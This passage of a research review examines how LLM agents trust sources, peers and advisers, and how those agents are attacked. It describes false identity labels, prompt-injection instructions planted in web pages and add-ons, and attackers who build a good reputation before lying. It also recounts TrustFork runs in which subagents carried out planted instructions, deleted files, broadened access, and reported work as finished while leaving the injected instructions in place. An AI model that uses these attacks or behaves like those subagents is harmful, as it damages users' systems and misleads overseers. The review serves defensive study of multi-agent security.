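1. A separate language model reads each result's title and text, with the source's name removed, and marks which of the user's requirements it meets.
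2. The researchers pair results from different websites that meet exactly the same requirements.
3. They show the agent the same list many times, moving every result along one place each time, so that each appears once in every position. They then compare how the two results in a pair did in the same position.
4. They fit a Bradley-Terry model, which rates competitors from the outcomes of paired contests and allows for the strength of their opponents.

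If β is a website's rating, with the average website at 0, and ν reflects how often comparisons end in a tie, the website's preference score is

(e^β − 1) ÷ (e^β + 1 + ν × e^(β/2)).

For example, a β of 0.6 and a ν of 2 give a score of 0.15, meaning the agent would select the website's results 15 percentage points more often than an average website's. All 12 agents favoured Walmart, by 11 to 25 points. Across the 12 most frequent websites, 110 of the 144 scores differed significantly from zero, with medians of +15 points for favoured websites and −18 for disfavoured ones.

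The researchers then paired results where one met all the requirements of the other plus one more. They counted only comparisons in which the agent selected one result and not the other. These are the medians:

| Source of the worse result | Source of the better result | Worse result won |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Disfavoured | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Disfavoured | Favoured | 2% |

The preference was strong enough to outweigh one of the user's own requirements, but the websites' names explain only part of it. Song and colleagues had classified websites as favoured because agents selected their results, and agents may have selected them partly for their clearer or fuller descriptions. When the researchers restored all the names and web addresses after hiding them, the scores of favoured websites rose by 5.8 points on average and those of disfavoured ones fell by 5.9. These averages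 cover more websites than the medians of 15 and 18, but the smaller changes suggest that much of the preference came from something other than the name.

A cleaner test swapped the websites' names but kept the titles and descriptions the same. In all three domains, every agent selected the same item more often when it appeared under the favoured name, although the effect was not always significant for accommodation. The gap ranged from 19 to 65 points for products, 3 to 24 for accommodation and 9 to 21 for papers.

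Missing information may justify part of this gap. Suppose a user wants a lamp for under $30 and neither description gives a price. The retailer's usual prices are then evidence about the lamp, and agents in the study did reason that a favoured shop is usually cheap. The researchers tested this explanation by adding the same acceptable price to both products. They also tried two instructions, one stating that a web address has no relation to price and the other that the disfavoured retailer is usually cheap. The table shows how often each model chose the favoured retailer's product:

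| Model | No change | Same price added | Told address is unrelated to price | Told disfavoured retailer is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3-8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Guesses about price seem to explain most of Tulu's preference but almost none of Qwen's. The experiment does not show whether Qwen was guessing about other missing facts, such as delivery or returns, or favoured the name for no reason.

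Training can produce such a preference. The researchers trained three small models on 5,000 choices between products from invented shops, rewarding the choice of the better product. When one shop had the better product in 80 per cent of the choices, the models later picked that shop's product 70 to 75 per cent of the time when both products met the request equally well. When the shop had the better product half the time, they picked its product about half the time. The models had learned something true about the shops but kept using it when the content made it irrelevant. Balanced training also nearly removed the same models' existing preference for Amazon over three other retailers.

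### Wrong answers from one's own group

The next experiments concern peers' answers instead of articles and products. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 models questions with a single correct answer, along with the answers of seven peers who all gave the same wrong one. A sentence in the prompt told the model which group it belonged to, and each peer's answer carried a group label. Conformity here means dropping the answer the model gives alone for the peers' wrong one:

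| Groups | No labels | Peers from own group | Peers from other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green, with no explanation | 13.3% | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 13.3% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT | 13.3% | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 13.3% | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The rise for peers from the model's own family and the fall for human peers were not significant. The effects were also smaller than in people. In a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, conformity rose from 32 to 58 per cent when the majority came from the participant's own group, and fell to 8 per cent when it came from another group.

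The colour labels are the clearest case of bias, because "Blue" and "Green" carry no information about who is right, yet they produced the largest difference between the two groups. A source's model family could carry information, but it would usually be a reason for a model to give more weight to sources from other families, because their mistakes are less likely to match its own.

A peer who gives the right answer helps people resist a wrong majority, but such a peer did not help the model in the same way. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, one such peer cut conformity from about 32 to 5.5 per cent. When Soffer and colleagues added a correct peer from the same group as the wrong majority, the model's conformity hardly changed. When the majority came from the model's own group and the correct peer from the other group, conformity rose from 16.7 to 21.4 per cent, so the model was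 wrong more often.

Most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned step by step in writing before answering. Conformity was then 6.7 per cent with unlabelled peers, 8.1 per cent with peers from their own group and 5.6 per cent with peers from the other group. Neither group's rate differed significantly from the unlabelled rate on average, though a small effect of the colours remained.

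Safety labels did not have this benefit. Models followed a wrong majority 19.6 per cent of the time when the prompt described it as safety-aligned, and 6.2 per cent when the prompt described it as the opposite. In both cases, they still gave extra weight to their own group. A safety label might be some evidence that a peer is honest, but it is little evidence that the peer can solve a logic puzzle.

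The majority was always wrong, so a model that ignored everyone would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore cannot show whether models that resisted the other group's mistakes would also have rejected its correct answers.

### Human experts, friends and other models

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, seem at first to contradict this work, because their models trusted human experts more than other language models. They asked four models yes-or-no questions from three datasets and added a sentence such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO." In other runs, the nine were friends or other language models. The researchers set the group's answer at random, so it was right half the time whatever the label. The table shows how often the models gave the group's answer when it was wrong:

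| Questions | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

The figures for friends were within about two points of those for language models, so the effect came from the word "expert", and being human added nothing noticeable. This agrees with the results of Soffer and colleagues, who used ordinary participants with no stated expertise as the human peers.

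A second experiment supports this reading. The models received conflicting answers from a human and another language model. They rarely changed their original answers, but when they did, they moved towards the human's answer 81 to 95 per cent of the time if the human was described as an expert. That fell to 28 to 40 per cent if the human was described as a friend, so in that case the models sided more often with the other language model. Stated competence therefore seems to matter more than whether the source is human. Neither study tested this directly by labelling some language models as experts and others as ordinary.

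The percentages in the two studies are not comparable because Bajaj and Tiganj counted every answer that matched a wrong group's, including cases where the model would have made the same mistake alone. On the moral questions, the models working alone gave the wrong answer 13 to 38 per cent of the time.

Following the experts was also probably not a bias. The models had no information showing that the researchers had set the answers at random, and agreement among nine experts is normally good evidence. For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers measured how far the wrong group moved the model's log-odds (the natural logarithm of its odds) on the reading questions. The average shift was 7.97 for experts, 3.70 for language models and 2.31 for friends, equivalent to likelihood ratios of about 2,900, 40 and 10. If nine informants make independent errors and are each right with probability p, their unanimous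 answer has a likelihood ratio of (p ÷ (1 − p))^9. A ratio of 2,900 is therefore correct if each expert is right about 71 per cent of the time, which is hardly excessive trust in an expert. However, real experts share some mistakes, so the true ratio would be lower for any given p.

### Ratings and decisions

In several experiments, researchers labeled a text as the judging model's own work or as another model's. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the same items scored about 4.9 when labeled as the judge's own and 4.5 when labeled as another model's, regardless of who had produced them. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that the name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, and that false labels could reverse a ranking.

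The size of a source label's effect may depend heavily on the text. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that Claude scored one text, called Chess, 0.77 points higher when the label named a rival, the reverse of self-preference. Researchers who test only one or two texts could easily mistake a quirk of the text for a general tendency.

A label that changes how an agent rates an answer may also not change what the agent does. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) found that models rated the same answer only 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to the model itself instead of another model. In a separate task, 34 model versions corrected every wrong answer under either label in the cases the researchers could match, but the task was too easy to reveal a small difference. In the anonymized debates described earlier, labels did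 change which answer agents finally chose.

### What the speaker stands to gain

A source's motives can be more informative than its name. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, used a Bayesian model in which a speaker values the listener's response to a recommendation at

λ × the listener's gain + (1 − λ) × the speaker's gain,

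where λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 to 1. A rational listener works backwards from the recommendation and discounts it if the speaker would have made it for the commission alone.

The researchers gave ten language models recommendations from 16 speakers: a stranger, neighbour, friend or lover who earned $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. They asked each model how much it trusted each speaker and how attractive each payment was. They then put those answers into the Bayesian model and compared its predictions with how much the recommendations influenced the language model. The correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length.

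This consistency largely disappeared with real advertising. On 300 sponsored passages from YouTube videos, none of the three models tested had a correlation above 0.19. Adding an instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the highest correlation to 0.31. The fit was generally worse for longer passages, so other details may have distracted the models from the motive. Even a model that trusted strangers far too much could achieve a perfect correlation, because the correlation shows only whether a model uses its own trust consistently.

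*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on tasks where bad advice does damage. The agents had to find a safe download among real malicious websites, choose a good offer among real listings that included a scam, or merge the one code change that fixed a security hole. A second model gave advice, which the prompt described only as a suggestion from an external adviser. On average across six models, malicious advice lowered success by 40.6 percentage points and helpful advice raised it by 19.9.

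The agents could often recognize that the malicious advice was bad. When asked to rate the advised action from −1 (against the goal) to 1 (ideal), they gave an average of −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the problem was naive trust in the adviser rather than an inability to evaluate the action. This is plausible, but asking for a rating may itself have prompted a more careful evaluation, and there were only 24 tasks. Satla and Nagaraj saw a similar effect when agents had to find a route to a reward. Misleading directions lowered two models' success by 14 and 19 points even when the whole map and all the rewards were visible.

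The remedy that Robinson and colleagues propose keeps the adviser's words away from the decision:

1. One call to the model extracts the action that the adviser recommends.
2. A second call rates that action without seeing the advice. The rating is v.
3. A third call chooses an action independently.
4. Ordinary software updates the agent's trust in the adviser, t. It follows the advice only if t is greater than c, the agent's estimated success rate when working alone.

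For the update, the software treats (1 + v) ÷ 2 as the likelihood that the adviser is helpful and calculates a Bayesian posterior, then moves t part of the way towards it:

new t = t + 0.5 × |v| × (posterior − t).

Under malicious advice, the method raised success by 36.4 points, about twice as much as a simple warning that the advice might be manipulative. Under helpful advice, it lowered success by 17.2 points. That leaves less than 3 of the 19.9 points that helpful advice originally added, which seems inconsistent with the researchers' claim that the method largely keeps the benefits of good advice. On average, the agents did about as well as they would have with no adviser.

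The formula helps explain why. If t starts at 0.5 and v is positive, the new t after one piece of advice is 0.5 + v² ÷ 4. An agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time alone would follow the advice only if v were above 0.89, but v averaged only 0.54 for helpful advice. The rule compares trust in the adviser with the agent's general ability, although it could have compared the two proposed actions directly.

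### Separating information from habit

Most of these experiments cannot show whether a model infers that a reputable source is more reliable or has only memorised which names to favour. If names usually carried information in its training, the model would choose the more reputable source either way. Telling the two apart requires varying how informative the source's identity is and checking whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Zhou and colleagues did this with peers' track records, and *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* does it with trust scores.

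In that experiment, five agents negotiated 20 deals in succession. Each deal needed four votes, and one agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. The honest agents learned to recognise the saboteur from its behaviour: by the fifth game in the main setting, 82.5 to 100 per cent of their assessments gave it the lowest score. The researchers then gave the agents instructions for using the scores, but in some runs they replaced the scores with 0.5 for everyone or with random numbers. The table shows how often the agents reached a deal in a second setting with fewer hard bargainers, where agents with learned scores chose their own criteria for trust:

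| Trust scores | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 36.5% |
| 0.5 for everyone, with instructions | 49.0% | 31.0% |
| Random, with instructions | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Learned, without instructions | 45.0% | 48.5% |
| Learned, with instructions | 68.5% | 52.5% |

When given instructions, both models did significantly better with learned scores than with random ones, so the gain came from real information about the other agents. The instructions helped Grok mainly by changing how it used its scores, not by making them more accurate. When the researchers gave Grok the instructions but kept the scores it had formed without them, the share of deals rose from 45.0 to 61.5 per cent.

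## Which kind of trust is easier to manipulate

Suppose an attacker wants the storage agent to delete the old volume before a good backup exists. If the agent trusts by source, the attacker can send a false report under a trusted peer's name, take over that peer, or run a peer that reports honestly until the agent relies on it and then lies. If the agent judges by content, the attacker needs a report that the agent will still believe after examining it. The report might be false but plausible, mention only the files that copied correctly, or include an answer to every objection.

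Once an agent accepts a false name, the attacker can use it for many messages, even badly written ones. An attacker who relies on persuasive content has to convince the agent again with each new claim, but doesn't need anyone's name or key. Persuasion also doesn't help when the agent can test the claim. For example, the agent can check a proposed factor of RSA-260 by division, however persuasive the argument for it.

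### What a false label can obtain

Mao and colleagues built a benchmark, TrustFork, to measure how much power an orchestrator gives a subagent because of its label. Its 1,890 tasks are based on 30 scenarios that each contain a hidden danger, such as a web page with planted instructions or an add-on with a harmful script. Each scenario has 63 versions, which combine seven ways of displaying identities, three goals for a risky subagent and three rules about how many subagents to consult.

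In every task, the orchestrator has four subagents and can change files only through them. One has secret instructions to ignore the danger, carry out the attack or seek more authority. The other three work for the user. The researchers tested 16 systems, with eight orchestrators under the OpenCode harness and four each under OpenClaw and Pi, and obtained 27,826 valid runs. A language model graded the runs, and its grades on the main measure matched those of human experts in 92.7 per cent of a sample of 96.

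That measure covers runs in which some evidence contradicted the risky subagent's response. On average, the orchestrators still adopted the response, or based a change to the system on it, in 72.0 per cent of those runs. The rate ranged from 48.0 per cent for Minimax-M3 under OpenClaw to 100 per cent for Kimi-K2.6. GPT-5.6-Sol had the lowest rate under OpenCode, at 48.6 per cent.

These figures describe a fairly rare situation, as Mao and colleagues counted only 760 runs, less than 3 per cent of the total, in which a subagent kept its authority after a contradiction. Higher rates also did not go with more harm. Under OpenCode, the two Kimi models had the highest rates but ended with the least harm. Mao and colleagues conclude that a low harm score can hide a bad decision process. This worry is reasonable, but the Kimi models may also have adopted the useful parts of a risky response and left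 out the dangerous ones.

Labels had their largest effect on whose response the orchestrator obtained. With true family labels, it obtained the risky response in 25.9 per cent of tasks. This rose to 74.6 per cent when the researchers reversed the labels, so that outsiders appeared to belong to the orchestrator's own model family and members of that family appeared to be outsiders. The later effects were much smaller. The risky response governed execution in 18.1 per cent of tasks with true labels and 25.3 per cent with reversed ones.

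These shifts may come partly from the subagent models, although Mao and colleagues attribute them to the label alone. They assigned only one of four sets of models to each version of a scenario, and in their worked examples the set changed along with the label.

When the orchestrators had to consult all four subagents, they adopted unsafe advice in 33.5 per cent of the tasks where some subagent gave it, compared with 63.8 per cent when they could choose how many to consult. But the danger reached the final state only five percentage points less often. A safer response was available in 84.0 per cent of tasks where another response recommended a dangerous action, but it decided the outcome in only 25.0 per cent.

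The timing of the orchestrator's correction mattered more. When the orchestrator heard from all four subagents, the danger spread in 13.4 per cent of tasks if it corrected itself before the first action, and in 56.5 per cent if it did so afterwards.

### Hiding identities and attesting them

The researchers tried three defences, all with Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator:

- Anonymization replaced the identities with neutral labels and removed model names from the subagents' replies.
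- Attestation checked each subagent's provider and model against a trusted record and showed the orchestrator the result.
- Verification blocked every change to the system until the subagent had made a fresh, read-only check.

The table shows the harm left at the end of the tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Anonymization | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
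| Attestation | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Verification | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Mao and colleagues call anonymization the most consistent defence because it improved 20 of 24 scores (eight measures under each of three harnesses). For example, the orchestrator overlooked risks less often under all three harnesses. But two of the four scores that got worse were for final harm, arguably the measure that matters most to a user.

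Attestation raised final harm under every harness, though by only 0.2 points under OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues say this is because attestation keeps the identity cue and makes it more credible. That explanation fits the OpenCode result, but attestation also improved 11 of the 24 scores, including six of the eight under Pi. Because the study used only one orchestrator and reported no margins of error, its results give reason to doubt that attestation reduces harm but are only weak evidence that it causes harm.

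Attestation could have corrected a false model or family label. For example, if the orchestrator's list showed an outsider as a member of the orchestrator's own family, publishing the outsider's real model would expose the error. But attestation covered only the provider and the model, so it would not have revealed the risky subagent's secret instructions.

In one run with truthful labels, the orchestrator, GPT-5.6-Luna, gave a GPT-5.6-Sol subagent permission to edit an add-on that contained planted instructions. A second subagent, which could only read files, warned that the planted instructions still worked. The orchestrator passed the warning to the first subagent, which left the instructions in place and reported that it had finished. Attestation would not have helped, because it would only have confirmed the first subagent's label, which was already correct.

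An attestation could also cover a subagent's starting instructions. That would expose a risky goal in them, but not one that the subagent picks up later from a web page.

Judging by content can't help an orchestrator much if it never sees the evidence. Verification improved six of eight scores under OpenCode and Pi but only two under OpenClaw, where the orchestrator saw a safer response in only 20.0 per cent of tasks across systems.

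### Persuasion without a trusted name

An attacker can also manipulate an agent without using a label. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, had one agent answer questions after reading the answers and reasoning of five peers, some of which had been secretly instructed to argue for a wrong answer. The peers had no titles or ranks, so the deciding agent could judge their expertise only from what they wrote.

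Most models withstood one or two adversaries among their five peers, but their accuracy collapsed with three. With five, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell below 10 per cent. More capable adversaries and longer arguments lowered accuracy more. On questions where the text gave the answer, accuracy began to fall with a single adversary, but fell less steeply as more joined. Most of the models are now old, but Ko and colleagues found a reasoning model similarly susceptible.

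Agreement is normally some evidence, and the deciding agent could not know that somebody had told the peers to lie, so part of this effect is not really a failure to judge content. The effect of length is harder to excuse, because the extra sentences supported the same wrong answer.

Repeated persuasion can also mislead models. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o kept a correct answer in only 27.3 per cent of cases after three rounds of misleading persuasion on MMLU-Pro, the best result among the nine models tested. *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single persuasive adversary lowered a debating group's accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30 per cent. Adding agents or rounds of debate did not reliably reduce the harm, and letting agents look up documents sometimes increased it, because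 the documents made flawed arguments seem more credible.

A confident agent can mislead its peers without meaning to. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three honest models debated plant diagnoses. Grok was among the least accurate of the three, but it changed its verdict in only 1.3 per cent of cases, and another model, Qwen-VL, cited Grok's reasoning 324 times when changing its own verdict.

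Truth has some advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argued most persuasively for positions they held, and concluded that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. This protects an agent only if somebody is there to refute the lie and the liar knows that it is lying. But in one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders did significantly better when they argued for the truth, while language models did not. Falsehoods were less persuasive to listeners who were already confident of the truth, so the listener's prior knowledge may matter more than the quality of the argument.

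*Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) reports that models that reason at length resist persuasion better, but also become much more persuasive when they share that reasoning. Asking subagents to show their reasoning therefore gives an orchestrator more to check, but also makes it easier for a mistaken or hostile subagent to convince it.

### One stubborn agent in a group

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, model how this pressure spreads. They borrow the Friedkin-Johnsen model from sociology, in which each agent revises its belief in every round:

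new belief = γ × initial belief + (1 − γ)α × current belief + (1 − γ)(1 − α) × average of neighbours' beliefs

Here γ is the agent's attachment to its initial belief, and α is its reluctance to change its current one. The average gives more weight to neighbours the agent trusts more.

Suppose γ is 0.2 and α is 0.5, so the three terms have weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Five honest agents begin with a belief of 0.9 in a true claim, and an attacker in the group always gives it 0. Everyone hears everyone, and each honest agent gives the attacker a share w of the trust it has in its neighbours. The honest agents' belief b stops changing when

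b = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4b + 0.4(1 − w)b, which gives b = 0.18 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4w).

If the agents trust all five neighbours equally, w is 0.2 and their belief settles at 0.64. If the attacker gains half of their trust, it settles at 0.45, so they think the true claim is probably false. If they hear only from the attacker, w is 1 and belief drops to 0.30. If γ is 0, any w above 0, however small, eventually brings belief to 0 because the attacker never changes its position.

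The model has no term for the quality of the attacker's argument, yet it explained between 85 and 98 per cent of the variation in language models' stated beliefs over ten rounds of discussion, depending on the language model and task. Abedini and colleagues then measured how often an attacker turned an honest agent's right answer into a wrong one, on questions that the group got right without an attacker. With six agents, this happened 65 per cent of the time when all messages passed through the attacker, 33 per cent when every agent heard every other agent, and 24 per cent when the attacker spoke only to a central agent. A hijacked orchestrator is therefore much more dangerous than a hijacked subagent.

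Making agents more stubborn protects them from the attacker, but it also makes them less likely to accept corrections from honest peers. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) proposes training models to resist misinformation while still accepting corrections. An honest dissenter may also help. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites work by Kumarappan and Mujoo in which one correct dissenter sharply reduced how often agents gave in, although Soffer and colleagues saw almost no benefit when the correct peer belonged to the same group as the wrong majority.

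### Reputations earned in order to abuse them

The operator could instead lower w for agents with poor track records. Abedini and colleagues gave each agent ten warm-up questions and set its trust score to the square of its accuracy, so an agent that got 80 per cent right scored 0.64. They showed each agent's score next to its messages and told the other agents to treat the scores as the main factor in deciding. The scores stayed fixed in one version, while in another the operator also updated them using a random fifth of the later questions, whose answers it knew.

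They also tested an attacker that knew which questions were the warm-up and answered those correctly. The table shows how often each attack succeeded:

| Attacker | Trust scores | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3 235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS 120B | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | None | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Always wrong | Fixed after warm-up | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
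| Right in warm-up only | Fixed after warm-up | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Right in warm-up only | Updated later | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

Fixed trust scores worked very well against the simple attacker but failed badly against the patient one. GPT-OSS 120B was the hardest model to mislead when no trust scores were used, and the easiest once the attacker had earned a good score. The models Zhou and colleagues tested failed in a similar way when a reliable peer suddenly became wrong, but here the attacker chose when to make that switch.

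The later updates, which Abedini and colleagues describe as an effective countermeasure, undid most of the damage. But the patient attacker still succeeded 22 per cent of the time on average across the five models, the same rate as an attacker facing no trust scores. For three of the models, the operator would have done better against this attacker without scores.

The test gives the attacker an advantage, since a real attacker would rarely know exactly when its probation ends. But it also makes the attacker easier to catch, because the attacker answered all the later questions wrong and any random check could expose it. An attacker that wanted only one volume deleted could stay honest about everything else, and the updates would probably never expose it in time, whatever fraction of reports the operator checked.

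### Credibility scores against a dishonest majority

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, make a stronger claim for track records: that they protect a group even when most of its members are adversaries. Each agent starts with a default score, such as 0.5. After every question, the score changes as follows:

new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

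The reward runs from −1 for a bad group answer to 1 for a good one, the contribution measures the agent's part in that answer, and η sets the learning rate. In most tests, an outside model, GPT-4o mini, judged both the reward and the contributions. If η is 0.2 and an agent with a score of 0.5 contributed half of a wrong answer, its score falls to 0.45. If the judge mistakes the answer for a right one, the score rises to 0.55 instead.

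The main tests used three adversaries and two honest agents. The scores raised the accuracy of a group of Qwen 2.5 7B agents from 65 to 75.5 per cent on GSM8K. On mathematics and statistics questions from another test, accuracy stayed close to 31 per cent with one to four adversaries among the five agents. A coordinator without the scores never exceeded 24 per cent.

Ebrahimi and colleagues report gains of 6 to 30 points for every model and benchmark, but their results range from a gain of 51 points to a loss of 7. On GSM8K, majority voting also beat the credibility scores, which should be impossible if three of five agents keep giving the same wrong answer. The adversaries evidently did not do this. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that some of them switched to the right answer during the discussion, which made the test easier than it would be with adversaries that never changed their answers.

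The protection also depends on the judge. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o mini with a 3-billion-parameter model as the judge, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54 per cent. On a sample of 50 programming problems, which even GPT-4o mini judged badly, a single agent solved 32 per cent before any discussion, while the group with credibility scores solved at most 16 per cent. A group can withstand a dishonest majority if an outside judge can recognise right answers, but, as Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge, the operator could then ask the judge to do the task.

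### What a second check adds

Source trust is easier to manipulate when an attacker can easily edit a label or has time to build a reputation, while content trust is easier to manipulate when the agent cannot test a claim and has to judge it by how convincing it sounds. Most messages between agents probably have some of both weaknesses, which is a reason to check both the source and the content.

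Suppose a source check lets through 10 per cent of false reports and a content check lets through 30 per cent. If the two fail independently, only 3 per cent of false reports pass both. But an agent that requires both checks also rejects more true reports. If each check rejects 5 per cent of true reports, the two together reject almost 10 per cent.

A Bayesian agent can accept a report that fails the content check if its source has a strong enough reputation. Suppose a source's word has a likelihood ratio of 199, but the details of its report are ten times as probable if the report is false. The combined ratio is still about 20 in favour. Accepting the report is sensible if the figures are right, but an attacker who captures such a source can get fairly implausible lies accepted. For an action as hard to undo as deleting the old volume, requiring a report to pass both the source and content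 checks is safer.

The 3 per cent figure depends on the checks being independent, which they aren't if, for example, trusting a source makes an agent less critical of what it sends. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, by Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, pairs of agents chatted for three turns before one tried to persuade the other. The small talk made GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 easier to persuade, even when the arguments were the same. If trust doubled the share of false reports that pass the content check, 6 per cent would get through instead of 3.

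Asking an agent how much it trusts a peer may not reveal the problem, because Buyl and colleagues found that models' stated trust had a weak or even strongly negative correlation with their behavior. It seems better to have the agent judge the content before it sees the name. A warning may not be enough either. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, the standard prompt included a warning to the team leader about its adviser's misleading advice, but the agents' names and order still strongly influenced whether the leader accepted a wrong solution.

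The checks can also miss the same errors. In TrustFork, when the contradicting evidence came from one subagent in the orchestrator's own model family, the orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 3.3 per cent when the evidence came from another family. The comparison isn't clean, because in the same-family cases the orchestrator had consulted the risky subagent first much more often (61.2 per cent of tasks, against 23.6), so the evidence had a stronger preference to overcome.

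A hijacked peer passes the source check, so only the content check can catch it. If the peer also supplies the evidence, the content check fails too. In one TrustFork run, a subagent changed a file's permissions as the user had asked. The subagent assigned to verify the work then followed a planted instruction, gave everyone access to a second file and reported no problems. The orchestrator accepted the report without looking at the second file.

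The same poisoned input can also reach both the worker and the checker. In another run, a subagent read a web page with a planted instruction to delete a file, and deleted the file. A second subagent read the same page to verify the first one's summary. It correctly confirmed that the summary was accurate, but it also carried out the planted instruction.

The storage agent would have the same problem if it asked for a log and the hijacked peer wrote it. To make the content check independent again, the storage agent would have to read the new volume itself, or have it read by another agent that had seen neither the peer's messages nor whatever misled the peer.

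## When an agent should defer to an authenticated peer

Suppose the storage agent knows that a message comes from its peer, and that the peer is usually right about the subject. It could let the peer's judgement replace its own, or it could consider that judgement along with everything else it knows. Philosophers who write about experts disagree about which is right, and the choice matters most when an expert says something that seems absurd.

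### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Linda Zagzebski defends preemption, the view that an authority's belief gives you a reason that "replaces my other reasons" instead of joining them. You still have the old reasons, but you stop using them. She compares this to stopping at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing your hurry against the price of a ticket. According to Baril's review of *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski's 2012 book, the reason also does not depend on the content of the authority's belief, so if the authority had believed the opposite, you would have had a reason to believe that instead. Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so an AI agent could presumably be one too.

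Zagzebski's main argument comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose someone makes up his own mind first and then gives some extra weight to the authority's answer. He makes mistakes as rarely as the authority when he ends up agreeing with it, but as often as before when he still overrules it, so he would do better to follow it every time. Zagzebski also describes an experiment in which a light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise. Rats always bet on green and are right 75 per cent of the time. People bet on green about 75 per cent of the time, so they are right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

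Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that an expert is an adviser, whose word people should weigh with their other evidence, as jurors weigh expert testimony. People could do as well as the rats without setting any reasons aside if they always gave the authority's word more weight than their other reasons combined. They could do even better by following the authority except when they are certain it is wrong.

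For yes-or-no reports, such exceptions help only if the agent is right more than half the time when it overrules its peer. Suppose the peer is right in 90 of 100 reports and the agent overrules eight of them. If the agent is right in five of those eight cases, it ends with 92 correct answers. If it is right in only three, it ends with 88. In Raz's argument, the agent has no other relevant information, so it could not pick out the exceptions. An agent that can open the database itself often has such information.

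A better argument for preemption comes from Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*. A pupil called Sara learns that Einstein denied that two events are always either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein had that experience too and was much better at judging what it showed. If she adds it to his verdict, she counts it twice and moves away from the better judgement. Grundmann limits the argument to cases where Sara has no reason to think any of the following:

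- that she has evidence the expert lacks
- that the expert relied on something outside his field
- that the same evidence allows more than one reasonable answer

In the storage example, suppose the peer starts with a probability of 0.1 that the database is damaged beyond repair, runs its tests and concludes that the probability is now 0.9. If the agent has no other evidence, it should adopt the peer's 0.9. If it instead treats this conclusion as a report with a likelihood ratio of 9 and applies the prior of 0.1 again, it gets 0.5, because it has counted the rarity of such damage twice. But the agent should adjust the peer's figure if it knows about a health check that the peer has not seen. Suppose healthy databases always pass this check, irreparable ones pass one time in ten, and this database passed. The odds of irreparable damage then fall from 9 to 0.9, and the probability to 0.47.

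It therefore seems right for the agent to let the peer's conclusion replace its own assessment of evidence the peer has already used well (preemption), and to weigh any other evidence alongside that conclusion. To tell which evidence the peer has used well, the agent has to know how the peer reached its conclusion. A peer can help by reporting its starting probability and test results along with its conclusion.

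### An authority that says something absurd

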